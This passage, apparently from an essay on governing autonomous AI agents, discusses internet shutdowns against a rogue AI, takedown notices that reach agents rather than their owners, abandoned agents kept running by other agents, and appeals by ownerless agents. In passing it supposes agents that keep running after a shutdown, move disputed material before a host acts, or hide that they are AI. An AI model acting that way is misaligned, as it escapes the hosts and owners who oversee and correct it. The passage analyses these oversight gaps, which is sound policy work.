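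The side effects would make either step very hard to justify. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on internet connections, as would the engineers trying to find the rogue AI. Spain's football blocks caused similar problems on a small scale, making hundreds of thousands of domains unreachable. A shutdown would also require thousands of independent networks in rival countries to cooperate, and the agents could keep running on any that stayed connected.

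These options make sense only against an AI that threatens a catastrophe and that nobody can isolate by other means. For an agent that sends spam or runs a fake shop, even a slow series of ordinary takedowns would be far better.

### Who receives the notice

A takedown notice is meant for someone who can read it and then fix the problem or object. On iLands, a notice might reach the agent, the user who created the agent, or PawLogic. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes how an agent called Valdris offered the games site Rascal News an adventure it had written. A member of staff replied with the site's policy against AI, without realising that the sender was an AI agent. Valdris then recorded in its public log that Rascal had said no.

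The refusal reached the agent, but there is no sign that its creator, a user called "Maltrix", saw it. That hardly matters for a sales pitch, but if the message had been a complaint about a stolen design, an agent might misunderstand it, argue, or move the design to another site before the host could act. PawLogic could still trace the account to Maltrix, and the press release gives an email address for the company.

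A user may also stop paying attention to an agent that is still running. iLands describes Sanctuary, the group behind the IOUs, as a mutual-aid network for "abandoned Agents", with shared custody. Tokens from other agents could keep such an agent running after its owner stops reading messages.

A service can make the account holder responsible for an agent even if they aren't monitoring it. The terms of Agoragentic, a marketplace for agents, make users responsible for what agents do with the users' credentials or under their authority. This works if the marketplace knows who the user is. With Automaton, a complainant might find only the agent's wallet and its creator's address, neither of which has to be linked to a name.

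In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo proposes that agents' messages should carry verifiable information about who authorised them, what they are allowed to do and how to reach someone who can stop them. Kgomo had received a polite sales email from an iLands agent that identified itself as an AI and promised to accept a refusal, but the email didn't show whether a person had approved sending it. A fraudulent agent could leave out the verifiable information, but mail providers could then treat its messages with more suspicion.

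Providers would have to give agents some benefit for identifying themselves as AI. Tenner complained that websites blocked it the same way whether or not it admitted to being an AI. If identifying an agent only makes a block more likely, its owner has a reason to hide what it is.

Appealing a takedown is even harder for an agent with no operator. In the United States, a customer who wants material restored after a copyright complaint must give a name, address and phone number, make a statement under penalty of perjury and accept a federal court's jurisdiction. An agent can fill in the form but can't be prosecuted for perjury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give customers reasons for removing their content, but it defines those customers as people or legal entities such as companies. An agent's owner can use these procedures, but an agent with no identifiable owner has no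 clear right to.

That could make such agents easy targets for false complaints. Suppose an agent sells harmless game adventures from its own website, and a competitor tells the host that the site is a scam. The host asks the account holder for an explanation within three days, but the owner abandoned the agent months ago. If the host treats silence as an admission, the competitor gets the site taken down without providing any evidence. Customers who have paid for an adventure but haven't downloaded it also lose access to it.

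The host should still read what the agent sends, because it can check a receipt or a copy of the files no matter who supplies them. If the evidence is unclear, the host could pause the site and keep its data for 30 days in case an owner appears. If the site is a live phishing page, the host should act at once and hear any objection afterwards. An owner who wants a chance to object before a shutdown can give the host the name of a person who will answer.
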